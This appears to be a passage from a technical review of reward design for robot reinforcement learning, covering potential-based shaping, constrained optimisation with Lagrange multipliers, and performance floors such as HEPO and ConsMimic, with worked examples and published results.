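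A designer could get around this by including the previous action in the state and using minus its effort as the potential, but the shaping rewards still wouldn't favor saving effort overall. Suppose an arm lifts a cube in 20 steps with an effort of 1 per step. Without discounting, it loses 1 on the first step. On each of the next 18 steps, it loses 1 for the new effort and gets back 1 for the previous effort. On the last step, the potential returns to zero and it gets 1 back. The total is zero, the same as for standing still.

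The potential can also depend directly on the action. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that the shaping then changes the Q-values of different actions by different amounts. The program has to undo this change whenever it picks an action, or the best policy can change. But once the change is undone, the robot ends up following the task reward alone, and effort again has no influence.

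Behboudian and colleagues found this error in a published method for turning any reward into a potential that the agent learns as it goes. They tested the method on a two-by-two grid, with advice that rewarded moving away from the goal. The agent never settled on the best route, even with more exploration. After they added the missing correction, the agent overcame the bad advice, but good advice slowed it down. To pick an action, the corrected method adds the latest potential to the Q-values, and this potential may differ from the one used to compute earlier rewards.

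Putting a reward term in potential form can weaken a real preference, such as one for the humanoid's height. With the direct term, the body stayed at an average of 0.596 metres, close to the target of 0.60. With the potential form, it rose to 0.639 metres. This is fine if the target was only meant to help the robot learn to run, but not if the robot has to fit under something. Jeon and colleagues kept the penalties on torque and abrupt actions as ordinary terms, and a designer of a robot arm can divide the reward in the same way. The weights of those ordinary terms still need to be chosen carefully.

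### Progress scores from a learned model

The distance to the handle is easy to compute, but for many manipulation tasks, such as folding a shirt, no simple formula measures the robot's progress. *Robo-Dopamine* (December 2025) instead trains a vision-language model to estimate progress from camera images and uses the estimate as the potential.

The model compares images from before and after a movement with images of the start and the goal. It estimates forward movement as a share of the distance that remains, and backward movement as a share of the distance already covered. Going from 60% to 80% progress counts as 0.5, because it covers half of what was left, and slipping from 60% to 30% counts as −0.5. This scaling keeps the running total between 0 and 1 even when the model makes errors. The final score averages three estimates, measured from the previous step, from the start and from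 the goal.

The training data came from about 3,400 hours of video of robots and people, and one human demonstration adapts the model to a new task. The robot then receives

$$r_t = \mathbb{1}[\Phi(s_{t+1}) \ge 0.95] + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

so the score supplies the shaping and also decides when the task is complete.

| Training | Success, 10 simulated tasks | Attempts needed | Success, 8 real tasks | Attempts needed |
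|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of 50 demonstrations | 31.5% | – | 9.8% | – |
| Reinforcement learning, sparse reward | 79.9% | 560 | 68.0% | 183 |
| Reinforcement learning, progress score | 81.0% | 395 | 95.2% | 150 |

The attempts counted are those needed to reach 80% of the final success rate. In simulation, the progress score barely changed the final success rate but cut the number of attempts by 29%, as expected from a term that guides learning without changing the goal. The gain on real robots is much larger, but the two methods there also used different learning algorithms, so shaping may account for only part of it.

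When a further test on three real tasks removed the potential form, success fell from 85.0% to 41.3%. The robots reached states that were nearly good enough and stayed there. This matches the warning that rewarding raw progress encourages an arm to stop short of the goal, but the size of the drop is surprising. Jeon and colleagues also rewarded the plain change in potential, and their humanoid ran well. One difference is that the humanoid also received a separate task reward at every step. If the manipulation robots had kept a separate reward of 1 for success, an arm at 90% progress would have gained about 1.1 by finishing safely and nothing by waiting. The drop is easier to understand if the robots lost that reward as well, or if finishing carried a high risk of undoing earlier progress.

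The proof in *Robo-Dopamine* assumes that the task never ends, whereas a real attempt does. Suppose the program doesn't reset the potential at the end, and an arm is holding a peg at 94% progress. If it pushes, it has a 30% chance of success and a 70% chance of dropping back to 30% progress for the rest of the attempt. Without discounting, and leaving out the starting potential, which is the same in both cases, holding still returns 0.94. Pushing returns

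$$0.3 \times (1 + 1) + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.81$$

The arm therefore gets more total reward by holding still, although pushing would be better under the success reward alone. Setting the potential to zero at the end of every attempt removes the problem.

A reset cannot correct a wrong judgement of success. The guarantee protects the best policy for the reward of 1, which the robot gets whenever the score reaches 0.95, even if the task is incomplete. In a separate test, the model misjudged the outcomes of 13 of 180 recorded attempts at stacking, folding and clearing a desk (92.8% accuracy). A robot that learns by trial and error may find the positions that cause such errors and return to them. *Robo-Dopamine* offers an optional safeguard that gives the score less weight when the estimates from the start and from the goal disagree, which tends to happen in unfamiliar situations. An independent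 check of success, such as a sensor that confirms the peg is in its hole, would protect against errors that both estimates share.

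## Constraints in place of fixed weights

Potential-based shaping can't express a lasting preference for low effort or smooth motion, so a designer who wants these still has to find a weight for each penalty. Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the weight with a limit. The robot maximises its task return, and each behavioural term becomes a cost that has to stay below a stated level:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_i}(\pi)\le d_i\ \text{ for every cost } i$$

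Here $J_r$ is the expected task return, $J_{c_i}$ is the expected amount of cost $i$, and $d_i$ is its limit. For an arm that opens cabinets, one cost could be the average motor power, with a limit of 20 watts. Another could be the share of steps on which the gripper presses too hard, with a limit of 1%.

### How training finds the weight

The usual method turns the limit back into a penalty, but with a weight that changes during training. For a single cost, the Lagrangian is

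$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big),\qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Take any policy and look for the λ that makes L smallest. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and L falls without bound as λ grows. If the policy meets the limit, the smallest value of L is simply the task return, which L reaches at λ = 0. The policy whose smallest L is highest is therefore the best one that meets the limit.

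Training approximates this by repeating three steps:

1. The robot runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, and the program measures the average cost $\hat J_c$.
2. An algorithm such as PPO improves the policy on the task reward minus λ times the cost.
3. The program updates the multiplier with a step size η:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_c - d)\big)$$

With a limit of 20 watts and a step size of 0.001, an arm that draws 50 watts raises λ by 0.03 per update. If it draws 15 watts, λ falls by 0.005. If the arm would stay below 20 watts without the constraint, λ drops to zero and the cost no longer affects the policy, whereas a fixed penalty would keep reducing task success to lower power.

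Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, note that a fixed penalty is the special case η = 0, in which the multiplier never changes. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about the weights that help a policy withstand disturbed observations. Ramirez and colleagues also argue that limits carry over between tasks more easily than weights, because a limit has the same units as the cost. In one of their examples, where a neural network had to work with at least half of its parameters removed, finding a suitable fixed weight took seven training runs, whereas a constrained method needs one.

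A multiplier that can fall may also help a robot that has stopped attempting the task. If an untrained arm flails and exceeds the power limit, λ rises until the arm holds still. The arm then draws less power than the limit allows, so λ falls and the penalty for moving shrinks, whereas a fixed weight would keep penalizing movement just as heavily. Recovery isn't guaranteed, because the arm's exploration noise may have shrunk in the meantime. When λ starts at zero and rises slowly, the effect resembles a reward curriculum.

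The limit has a physical meaning only if the program doesn't discount the penalty. For the walking robot described earlier, a limit of 60 on the discounted penalty would rule out steady walking, which has a discounted penalty of 92, but allow the late sprint, which has a discounted penalty of 53 even though it uses twice the energy.

### Three policies and one limit

A limit on an average has a weakness that is easy to see with three policies.

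| Policy | Success rate | Effort per episode | Score at weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 10 | 1 − 10w |
| B | 50% | 6 | 0.5 − 6w |
| C | 0% | 0 | 0 |

With a weighted sum, A scores highest when w is below 0.1, and C scores highest when w is above 0.1. At w = 0.1, A and C both score 0 and B scores −0.1, so B is never the best choice at any weight.

Suppose the designer replaces the weight with a limit of 6 on average effort. B meets this limit exactly, but the robot can do better by running A in 60% of episodes and doing nothing in the rest. Its average effort is then 0.6 × 10 = 6, and its success rate is 60% instead of 50%. When the robot does try, it uses as much effort as before.

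The multiplier settles around 0.1, where A and C tie. With a step size of 0.001, λ rises by 0.004 after each update with A and falls by 0.006 after each update with C. These changes cancel out if A is the current policy for 60% of the updates. Training can therefore meet the limit on average while the policy switches between always trying and never trying. The designer gets whichever policy is in place when training ends.

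A robot that faces varied situations can choose when to stay idle based on the situation. If some cabinet doors are stiff, the easiest way to meet an average limit is to open the light doors and leave the stiff ones closed. A designer who wanted every door opened gently would consider this a specification failure.

### Limits per episode and per step

If the limit of 6 applies to each episode separately, A is no longer allowed and B becomes the best policy. The success rate drops from 60% to 50%, but idle episodes can no longer offset strenuous ones. A weighted sum can also make B the best policy if it penalizes only effort above 6. A exceeds that level by 4 and scores 1 − 4w, while B scores 0.5 at any weight, so B scores higher when w is above 0.125. The policy needs the effort already used in the episode as an input, because the amount left depends on it.

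A per-step limit restricts how hard the arm works at any moment but not how much it works in total. If A spreads its 10 units over 20 steps, it uses 0.5 per step. Under a limit of 0.3, the arm could still use 10 units by taking 34 steps, if the slower pull opens the door.

C meets all of these limits. Only the task reward encourages the robot to move, unless the designer also constrains task performance.

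Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MDPO*, combined a limit on the total cost per episode with a limit on the worst single step, for five simulated tasks with dexterous hands. Algorithms that add up costs can't handle a worst step directly. The program therefore keeps the highest cost so far, $M_t$, and counts only increases beyond it:

$$D_t = \max(0,\ c_t - M_t)$$

If the costs in four steps are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9, the highest cost so far, $M_t$, starts at 0 and increases by 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.4. These increases add up to 0.9, the cost of the worst step, so limiting their sum also limits the cost of the worst step. The policy also observes $M_t$.

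On two of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues tried each limit alone. With only the limit on the total, the hand had more brief violations, since each adds little to the total. With only the per-step limit, it learned the task more slowly and less steadily. Removing a limit can't make the best allowed policy worse, so the slowdown presumably came from the learning process.

*SafeDojo* (2026) trains a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and instructions into robot movements, to move an arm around obstacles. It measures the risk of an attempt as the average predicted probability of contact over the 16 riskiest steps, a compromise between averaging over every step and taking the maximum. A long stretch of safe movement therefore can't offset a collision. The limit is 0.2 and the step size is 0.05.

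The main score in *SafeDojo* counts an attempt only if the arm completes the task without a collision, so an arm can't score well by staying still. With obstacles near the target object, as in training, the paper's method scored 8.25 percentage points higher than the best competing method. With obstacles along the path, which the arm hadn't met in training, it was only competitive with the strongest method that learns without a world model.

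### A power budget underwater

The clearest example of a limit in physical units comes from underwater vehicles. In *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Tao and Liu (2026) used PPO to train three simulated vehicles on four tasks. They compared a reward with no energy term, a reward with a fixed-weight term favoring small thruster commands, and a limit on average electrical power enforced with a Lagrange multiplier. The table gives the success rate and average power for four of the 12 combinations of vehicle and task.

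| Vehicle and task | No energy term | Fixed weight | Power limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six thrusters, figure of eight | 71%, 2,054 W | 72%, 2,027 W | 92%, 1,664 W |
| Eight thrusters, figure of eight | 100%, 1,893 W | 100%, 2,165 W | 100%, 1,448 W |
| Tilting propellers, spiral | 99%, 2,378 W | 97%, 2,105 W | 100%, 834 W |
| Tilting propellers, hovering | 71%, 1,908 W | 18%, 2,029 W | 56%, 751 W |

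The power limit led to the lowest power use in all 12 combinations, 14% to 65% less than with no energy term in the reward. The fixed weight increased power use in six of the 12. The multiplier typically rose while the vehicle drew too much power, then fell and settled.

That last result is weaker evidence against fixed weights than it seems. The fixed-weight reward measured the size of the commands, but the limit applied to electrical power, which also depends on the direction of thrust. A fixed weight on measured power, tuned for each vehicle, might have done much better.

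When the vehicle with tilting propellers had to hover, the limit cut power by 61% and lowered success by 15 percentage points. Wang and colleagues explain that the tight budget removed the strong corrections the vehicle had used to hold its position. They describe the budget as a setting that the operator can choose openly, which is fair, but the operator can't tell from a budget in watts how much success will drop. The paper also doesn't report the budgets, so readers can't check how closely the vehicles met them.

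### Standing up without a reward

Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, set the task reward to zero and wrote the whole task as limits. Their robot has six telescopic legs with wheels and must stand up from an arbitrary pose. At the last step, each leg joint must be within 0.001 radians or 0.001 metres of its target, and the body must be level. The robot must never fall or touch the floor with its body, and its hip joints must stay below 2 radians per second. Training sets a separate multiplier for each limit, and these multipliers act as the relative weights.

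A limit can apply at one chosen step or over the whole episode, and it can bound either a probability or an average value. The limit on the final pose applies at one step, so it doesn't restrict how the robot gets there. If the robot does nothing, it violates this limit, and the multipliers for the pose keep rising.

The robot stood up in simulation with only the pose and fall limits, while all five hand-made rewards failed. Ishihara and colleagues don't claim that no reward could work, and a determined designer would try many more than five. Adding the limit on hip speed lowered the highest speed from 8.9 to 1.1 radians per second. With all the limits in place, the final tilt was below 0.1 degrees. The real robot then stood up from all 19 poses tested.

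But limits don't remove the exploration problem. A limit on the final pose gives no guidance before the last step, much like a sparse reward, so training began near the upright pose and moved gradually to harder ones. PPO with Lagrange multipliers still failed to learn the task, as did a method that ends episodes when the robot breaks a limit. SAC with multipliers learned it, and a version of SAC that estimates the whole distribution of returns learned it faster. The approach also doesn't suit tasks with no fixed target, such as walking as fast as possible.

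### Weights computed from the limit

A multiplier needs many updates to climb from zero, and the robot may break the limit in the meantime. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, compute the weights directly from how close each penalty is to its limit. With $R_i$ as the estimated penalty, including a margin for random variation, and $\tau_i$ as its limit, the weight on the task reward is

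$$\lambda_0 = 1 - \min\Big(1,\ \sum_i (R_i/\tau_i)^2\Big)$$

and the penalties share the rest. A walking robot that tilts sideways by half the allowed angle gives the task reward a weight of 0.75. At the full angle, the weight is zero and the robot learns only to tilt less.

The method was tested on a simulated four-legged robot that weighs 60 kilograms, with a limit of about 10 degrees on its tilt. After 500 episodes the robot walked at 0.6 metres per second, compared with about 0.3 for a fixed penalty whose weight was chosen by grid search. Both methods almost always kept the robot within the limit during training, but a method with Lagrange multipliers let it tilt by about 20 degrees. The real robot learned to walk in under an hour and didn't fall in any of five trials.

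The rule works best when good behaviour incurs almost no penalty, as with tilt but not effort. If opening a cabinet takes 70% of the allowed effort, the task reward has a weight of only 0.51, even though the arm is well within its limit. In that case, a Lagrange multiplier would fall to zero. In a test where the torque penalty couldn't reach zero, a one-legged robot still hopped 20% farther than with the standard reward and used 57% less torque, but Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong could no longer guarantee that it wouldn't fall.

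### A force limit on a real arm

*PPO-EAL* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained an arm in simulation to push a gear onto a shaft until its teeth engaged, then ran the policy on real hardware. The method limited the share of steps with a contact force above 15 newtons to 0.2%. The arm succeeded in 80% of 20 real tests, compared with 30% for plain PPO. In successful attempts, the average peak force fell from 53.4 to 28.7 newtons.

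The peak force is still nearly twice the 15-newton threshold. The limit allowed one step in 500 to exceed the threshold by any amount, and it applied in the simulator, where contact forces may differ from those on the real arm. A designer who wants to protect a gear from a single hard push needs a limit on the peak force.

Plain PPO had no force term, so the test shows that limiting force helped, but a tuned force penalty might have helped as much. The other manipulation studies also lack a comparison with a tuned penalty. Zhou and colleagues compared constrained methods only with one another, and none of the six methods that *SafeDojo* is compared with uses a fixed collision penalty. The four-legged robot provides the best comparison with a tuned penalty, and the winning method there didn't use a Lagrange multiplier.

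### Choosing a limit

Effort and smoothness often have no natural limit, which makes them awkward to constrain. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties may suit soft preferences better. But some quantities do have a limit, such as the speed a servo can reach or the power a battery can supply. Where there is no such limit, the designer can train once without the smoothness term, measure the jerk, and set the limit at half that value.

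A penalty with a threshold may also need less precise tuning. *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a flying robot on a hooking task and penalises changes of action only above a threshold. The robot completed the task at penalty weights of 0.02, 0.2 and 2.0, although the hooking rewards had a total weight of only 0.6. An ordinary smoothness penalty prevented learning at the larger weights. Changing the threshold had little effect on the task reward, and lower thresholds gave smoother motion. These results cover one task and a moderate range of thresholds, and a threshold below what the task requires would presumably make the penalty work against the task again.

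### Limits that the robot can't meet

A limit can be impossible to meet. If an arm needs 5 watts just to hold itself up and the limit is 3 watts, λ rises at every update until the task reward has almost no effect on training. More often, the robot can meet the limit, but only by not doing the task.

Wang et al. and Zhou et al. both cap the multipliers (λ) to stop them growing indefinitely. Once λ reaches the cap, though, it acts as a fixed penalty, and the robot may keep exceeding the limit. The designer should therefore log λ alongside the success rate. If λ keeps climbing while the robot still exceeds the limit, the limit is probably too strict or the policy is adapting too slowly.

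Missing a limit doesn't always ruin the task. Ding and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with several sets of limits. When they allowed excessive joint torque on only 0.001% of steps, their method did not meet every limit, but the reward barely changed. The robot that stood up also touched the floor slightly with its body, scoring 0.6% on a measure that was meant to be zero.

### Oscillating multipliers

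*ShieldVLA* (2026) lists known weaknesses of Lagrangian methods, including oscillating multipliers, sensitivity to settings, and limits that hold only on average. The multiplier λ oscillates because it lags behind the cost. While the cost is above the limit, λ keeps rising even if the cost is already falling fast. By the time the cost reaches the limit, λ is too high, so the cost drops far below the limit and the robot does less of its task than it could. Then λ falls, often too far, and the cost rises again.

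Ding and colleagues reduce this by adding the latest change in cost to the update:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d) + k\,(J_c - J_c^{\text{old}})\big)$$

Suppose the limit is 20 watts, η and k are both 0.01, and the power has just fallen from 40 to 30 watts. The ordinary update would raise λ by 0.1, but the added term is −0.1, so λ stays where it is while the power continues to fall. The method also subtracts a penalty on the square of any excess over the limit, which pushes the policy back before λ has time to rise.

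They tested this on a simulated arm that had to reach a target pose, with limits on how often its joints and hand could move too fast. Without the added damping term, the method earned an average reward of 35.4 but ended slightly above the limit on hand speed. With the term, it met both limits and earned 33.7. Plain PPO, with no limits, earned only 18.5. A limit can't raise the best possible reward, so plain PPO must have stopped at a poor policy, and limiting the speed seems to have helped the arm learn.

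The step size still needs tuning, but a poor choice does less harm than a poor penalty weight because the step size doesn't change what the designer asked for. On a small classification problem, Ramirez and colleagues met a target level with step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude, but none of the fixed weights they tried on the same grid met it. Robot training is noisier. When Ding and colleagues repeated the four-legged task with five random seeds, the undamped method clearly met all three limits in one run and the damped method in two. A designer therefore has to test each trained policy against the limits.

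## Requiring task performance to stay above a reference

A robot can meet any limit on effort by standing still. A designer can rule this out by turning the constraint around. The program may then use the auxiliary terms freely, as long as task performance doesn't fall below that of a reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_{\text{task}}(\pi) + J_{\text{aux}}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\text{task}}(\pi)\ge J_{\text{task}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

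The three policies from the previous section have success rates of 100%, 50% and 0% and efforts of 10, 6 and 0. Suppose the reference succeeds 90% of the time and the program minimizes effort while keeping average success at or above that rate. The solution is to run the first policy in 90% of episodes and do nothing in the rest, for an average effort of 9. The robot can still idle in one episode out of ten because the requirement applies to average success. But the designer has set the acceptable loss of success directly, without needing to know how much effort the task takes.

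### A floor for exploration bonuses

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) sets a minimum on task performance for agents trained with exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. These bonuses help in games where points are rare but can distract the agent where points are easy to find. In a toy example, the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends in a particular spot at the top of a map. Objects in a corridor at the bottom change place every episode, so the corridor always looks new. With a fixed weight on the bonus, the agent was drawn to the corridor and earned less task reward than an agent without the bonus.

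The EIPO method requires the agent to earn as much task reward as the best possible policy. Nobody knows that amount in advance, so EIPO trains a reference policy on the task reward alone and uses its return instead. A Lagrange multiplier raises the weight on the task reward when the main policy falls behind the reference and lowers it when the main policy is ahead. One policy collects data while the other is trained, and they swap roles when the objective stops improving. In the toy example, the multiplier fell for the first 500,000 steps, which gave the bonus more influence. It rose again after about a million steps, once the agent had found the goal.

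Across 61 Atari games, an EIPO run had a 65% chance of scoring higher than a PPO run trained on the task reward alone. A run with a fixed-weight bonus had a 49% chance, so on average the bonus didn't help. On a smaller set of games, EIPO also beat a fixed-weight bonus whose weight Chen and colleagues had tuned for each game.

They also tested a method that keeps the main policy close to the reference but sets no floor on task performance. Compared with plain PPO, it did no better than an ordinary bonus did. On games where bonuses help, its average score was 1.5 on a scale where plain PPO scores 1, while EIPO's was 436. EIPO's average is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 109 to 875, but even the low end is far above 1.5. A task-only reference seldom finds the reward in such games, so staying close to it keeps the main policy from finding the reward too.

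*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* raises the same concern about staying close to a fixed reference. Its experiments also replaced the reference in each round with the previous round's policy, but this improved performance only slightly. A floor on task performance, by contrast, compares only the two policies' task returns, so the main policy can behave quite differently from the reference.

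EIPO improved performance less consistently when used with a second type of exploration bonus. Chen and colleagues suggest that the method's settings may depend on the bonus, or that the second bonus may be worse. They also propose using the method for reward shaping, since the formula is not specific to exploration.

### HEPO

Lee and colleagues, from the same laboratory at MIT, took up this proposal in their study of 29 simulated tasks. Their method, HEPO (Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization), changes the reference to a policy $\pi_H$ trained only on the dense reward, which they call the heuristic reward. The objective has the same form as the one at the start of this section, with the return from the dense reward as $J_{\text{aux}}$.

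This reference was chosen because policies trained on the task reward alone often do much worse on complex robot tasks. The reference is also the policy the designer would otherwise have used.

Each round of training has three steps:

1. The main policy and the reference each collect half of the episodes.
2. PPO updates both policies on all of the episodes. The reference learns from the dense reward h. The main policy learns from the task reward r and the dense reward combined, as $(1+\lambda)\,r + h$.
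3. The program estimates the difference in task return and updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda-\eta\,[J_{\text{task}}(\pi)-J_{\text{task}}(\pi_H)]\big)$$

The multiplier λ starts at zero, so the main policy initially trains on the sum r + h. If the main policy does worse at the task than the reference, λ rises. At λ = 3, for example, each unit of task reward counts four times. Once the main policy does better than the reference, λ falls, but the weight on the task reward never drops below 1.

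To let PPO learn from the other policy's data, HEPO weights each action by the ratio of its probability under the policy being updated to its probability under the policy that took it. This works poorly if the two policies behave very differently. The estimate of λ's gradient was unstable, so the implementation uses the median of the last eight estimates.

HEPO needs no more simulated experience than ordinary PPO, because its two policies share a batch of the usual size. But it needs more memory and computation, because it trains both policies, each with one critic for the task reward and another for the dense reward.

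### Results on the benchmark tasks

Lee and colleagues compared HEPO with six other methods on nine Isaac Gym tasks and 20 Bi-DexHands tasks, using five random seeds per method.

| Method | Reward used | Result across the 29 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Dense reward only | h | Baseline |
| Task reward only | r | Generally worse than the baseline |
| Fixed weight | r + h | Slightly worse than the baseline |
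| Potential-based shaping | r, with h as the potential | No better than the task reward only |
| HuRL | r, with a dense term on a schedule | Better than the task reward only, but not the baseline |
| EIPO | r and h, with a task-only reference | Better than the task reward only, but not the baseline |
| HEPO | r and h, with a dense-reward reference | Better than the baseline |

On average across the tasks, a HEPO run had a 62% chance of beating a dense-reward run on the same task, by any margin. The lower end of the confidence interval was above 50%, so the advantage is unlikely to be due to chance. HEPO also had the highest average score after Lee and colleagues rescaled the returns and dropped the top and bottom quarters of the runs.

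The improvement is modest, but the heavily engineered dense rewards were a strong baseline. All methods also used the benchmarks' PPO settings, which presumably suited those rewards and may have put the task-only and potential-based methods at a disadvantage.

Even with the floor, HEPO may not beat the baseline consistently. The floor comes from the reference policy inside HEPO, which collects only half of its own training data and may be weaker than a policy that PPO trains separately on the dense reward. HEPO also enforces the floor only approximately.

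Lee and colleagues tested parts of the method on three tasks: a four-legged walker, an arm that opens a cabinet and a hand that turns a cube. With a task-only reference, HEPO did better than training on the task reward alone but clearly worse than with the dense-reward reference. When the policies took turns collecting data, as in EIPO, performance dropped midway through training and never fully caught up. HEPO also did well over a wide range of weights on the dense reward, whereas the plain weighted sum was sensitive to the weight on all three tasks.

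These tests don't isolate the effect of the floor. The reference collects half the data, so replacing it with a weaker policy also gives the main policy worse experience to learn from. A version with two policies, shared data and λ fixed at zero would show how much the multiplier contributes, but neither test includes one.

HEPO also worked outside these benchmarks. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where points are very rare, HEPO needed only a fifth of the data to match the published result of PPO with an exploration bonus. Combined with SAC, it matched HuRL on a sparse-reward task where a simulated arm has to reach a target position, although only HuRL's settings had been tuned for that task.

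### Rewards written by students

Isaac Gym's dense reward for the cabinet task shows how much engineering such a reward can involve. It rewards the robot for bringing the gripper close to the handle, aligning the two, placing one finger above the handle and one below, and pulling the drawer out. It adds bonuses when the drawer is open by 1, 20 and 39 centimetres, and the last two depend on the fingers' position. It also subtracts a penalty on squared actions, and if a finger reaches too far past the handle, the whole reward for that step becomes −1. The task reward is 1 for each step on which the drawer is open by more than 39 centimetres.

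Lee and colleagues asked twelve graduate students, with varying experience in machine learning and robotics, to write dense rewards for this task in a short time. Each student trained a policy on their reward, then revised the reward after watching videos and looking at the learning curves. One group trained with PPO and the other with HEPO, so that the rewards wouldn't all suit the same algorithm. Lee and colleagues then trained both algorithms on all twelve final rewards.

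With the students' hastily written rewards, PPO averaged 0.44 and HEPO averaged 0.94, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is PPO with the benchmark's own expert reward. These averages again leave out the top and bottom quarters of the runs. HEPO was clearly better on nine of the twelve rewards.

However, PPO learned only from the students' rewards, while HEPO also received the task reward. A fairer comparison would have trained PPO on each student's reward plus the task reward with a fixed weight, but Lee and colleagues report no such result for this study. HuRL and potential-based shaping did receive the task reward and both scored 0.00, so access to it was not enough. But both methods change the form of the dense reward, so their scores don't indicate how well PPO would have done with the two rewards simply added.

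Among the rewards Lee and colleagues examined, three on which PPO did poorly had much the same terms as the benchmark's reward but different weights. In one of them, the action penalty had a weight of 1, whereas Lee and colleagues give the original weight as 7.5. A lighter action penalty is unlikely to make an arm fail at opening a cabinet, so the other weights in that reward probably mattered more. HEPO scored close to 1 or higher on all three.

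Two other students got the sign of the distance term wrong, so the arm received reward for moving away from the cabinet. A floor does little about this mistake because the reference learns to move away and never opens the drawer. The main policy then has a floor of zero and a dense reward for moving in the wrong direction.

HEPO's scores on the twelve rewards also had a correlation of 0.9 with PPO's, so better rewards still led to better policies. According to the abstract in *hepo*, Improbable AI's code repository for the method, HEPO consistently beats the dense-reward policy regardless of the reward's quality. HEPO clearly won on nine of the twelve rewards, which supports a somewhat weaker claim.

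### Improvement or an unchanged optimum

Lee and colleagues use their results to argue that designers should aim for improvement rather than an unchanged best policy:

1. A designer has a limited amount of training and wants the best task performance at the end of it.
2. Potential-based shaping guarantees only that the best policy stays the same, and training may never reach that policy.
3. In their experiments, potential-based shaping did worse than training on the dense reward directly.
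4. Designers should therefore require the trained policy to improve on the one that the dense reward produces.

The second step is right, as the arm that never learned to pull a cube with a tool showed.

The third step is much weaker because Lee and colleagues used the dense reward as the potential, so the shaping term at each step was $\gamma h_{t+1} - h_t$. A useful potential estimates how much reward the robot can still earn from a state, but a dense reward measures only how well the current step went. On the Shadow Hand task, for example, the dense reward includes a bonus of 250 for turning the cube to its target. The shaping term therefore adds about 247.5 just before each success and subtracts 250 one step later, while the task reward for the success is 1. These large rewards cancel out over the episode, but they make it hard for a critic to detect the task reward.

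Many of the dense rewards also contain action penalties, so this potential depends on the action as well as the state, which the original theorem doesn't cover. The poor result is therefore weak evidence about well-chosen potentials, such as the height and posture terms that helped the running humanoid. Lee and colleagues conclude that the guarantee "rarely holds in practice", but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a robot will learn quickly.

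HEPO doesn't guarantee improvement either. Adjusting λ pushes task performance toward the floor but doesn't ensure that it gets there, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge having no proof that training converges to the best policy.

A better argument for a floor is that it can handle behavioural terms, which the potential form can't. The designer can keep an ordinary effort penalty and limit how much success the robot gives up for it. For shaping terms, the potential form protects the task in a way that HEPO doesn't. In the hovering-arm example, a reference policy trained only on the reward for being near the goal never finishes, so the floor is zero and the plain sum still gives more reward for hovering than for finishing. The potential form would give more reward for finishing.

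### Choosing the reference

If the reference never succeeds, every policy meets the performance floor. In the earlier example, an arm earns 10 for lifting a cube. If its effort penalty totals 12 per lift, standing still earns 0 and lifting earns 10(1 + λ) − 12, so lifting earns more only if λ is above 0.2.

| Reference | Its task return | Best policy under the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the effort penalty alone, stands still | 0 | Stand still |
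| Trained on the task reward, never finds it | 0 | Stand still |
| Trained on the task reward, lifts in 70% of episodes | 7 | Lift in 70% of episodes |
| Trained on the task reward, always lifts | 10 | Always lift |

In the first two rows, nothing pushes λ above zero, so the main policy trains on the same sum that makes standing still the best choice. HEPO's usual reference, trained only on the auxiliary reward, produces the situation in the first row if that reward consists only of penalties. The benchmark rewards avoid this because they also contain guidance and, in many cases, a bonus for success. EIPO's task-only reference produces the situation in the second row when the task reward is too sparse.

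A designer who wants to add effort or jerk penalties therefore needs a reference policy that can already do the task, for example one trained on the task reward with shaping terms but no penalties. The first stage of Freitag and colleagues' curriculum produces such a policy, but their method doesn't enforce a minimum level of task performance in the second stage.

A reference that succeeds only some of the time is less of a problem, since the main policy can still do better. *TGRL* (2023) gives related evidence from a method that balances a teacher's guidance against the task reward. In Tiger Door, a small task, students reached 100% success even when the teacher succeeded only 40% of the time. On a harder task, where SAC alone never succeeded, students did better than their imperfect teachers but stayed below 100%.

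### A floor for movement style

*Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets a floor on task performance for robots that must do a task while imitating the style of recorded movements, which may not suit the task. Its method, ConsMimic, first trains the policy on the task reward alone and records its average task return. It then maximises the style reward while keeping the task return above a chosen fraction of the best average seen so far. If style training raises that best average, the floor rises too.

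This method needs only one policy because the reference is a stored number. The designer also chooses how much performance to give up. The stored value never falls, so a lucky batch of episodes could set a floor that the policy can't stay above. Requiring only a fraction of the stored value leaves some room for this.

Wen and colleagues tested ConsMimic on a simulated arm that had to reach a target efficiently, while the recorded movement followed a wavy path. With the fraction at 1, the arm did not imitate the recording. At 0.9 it imitated some of its style, and at 0.8 it followed the recording fully while still meeting the floor on task performance. When the style reward was fixed at half the total weight, the arm struggled to learn the task.

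The results were similar on harder tasks. A simulated humanoid had to walk on stairs and stepping stones while imitating a recording of walking on flat ground. It failed when the style reward had half the weight. With ConsMimic, it kept a task reward close to that of task-only training and imitated the recording better.

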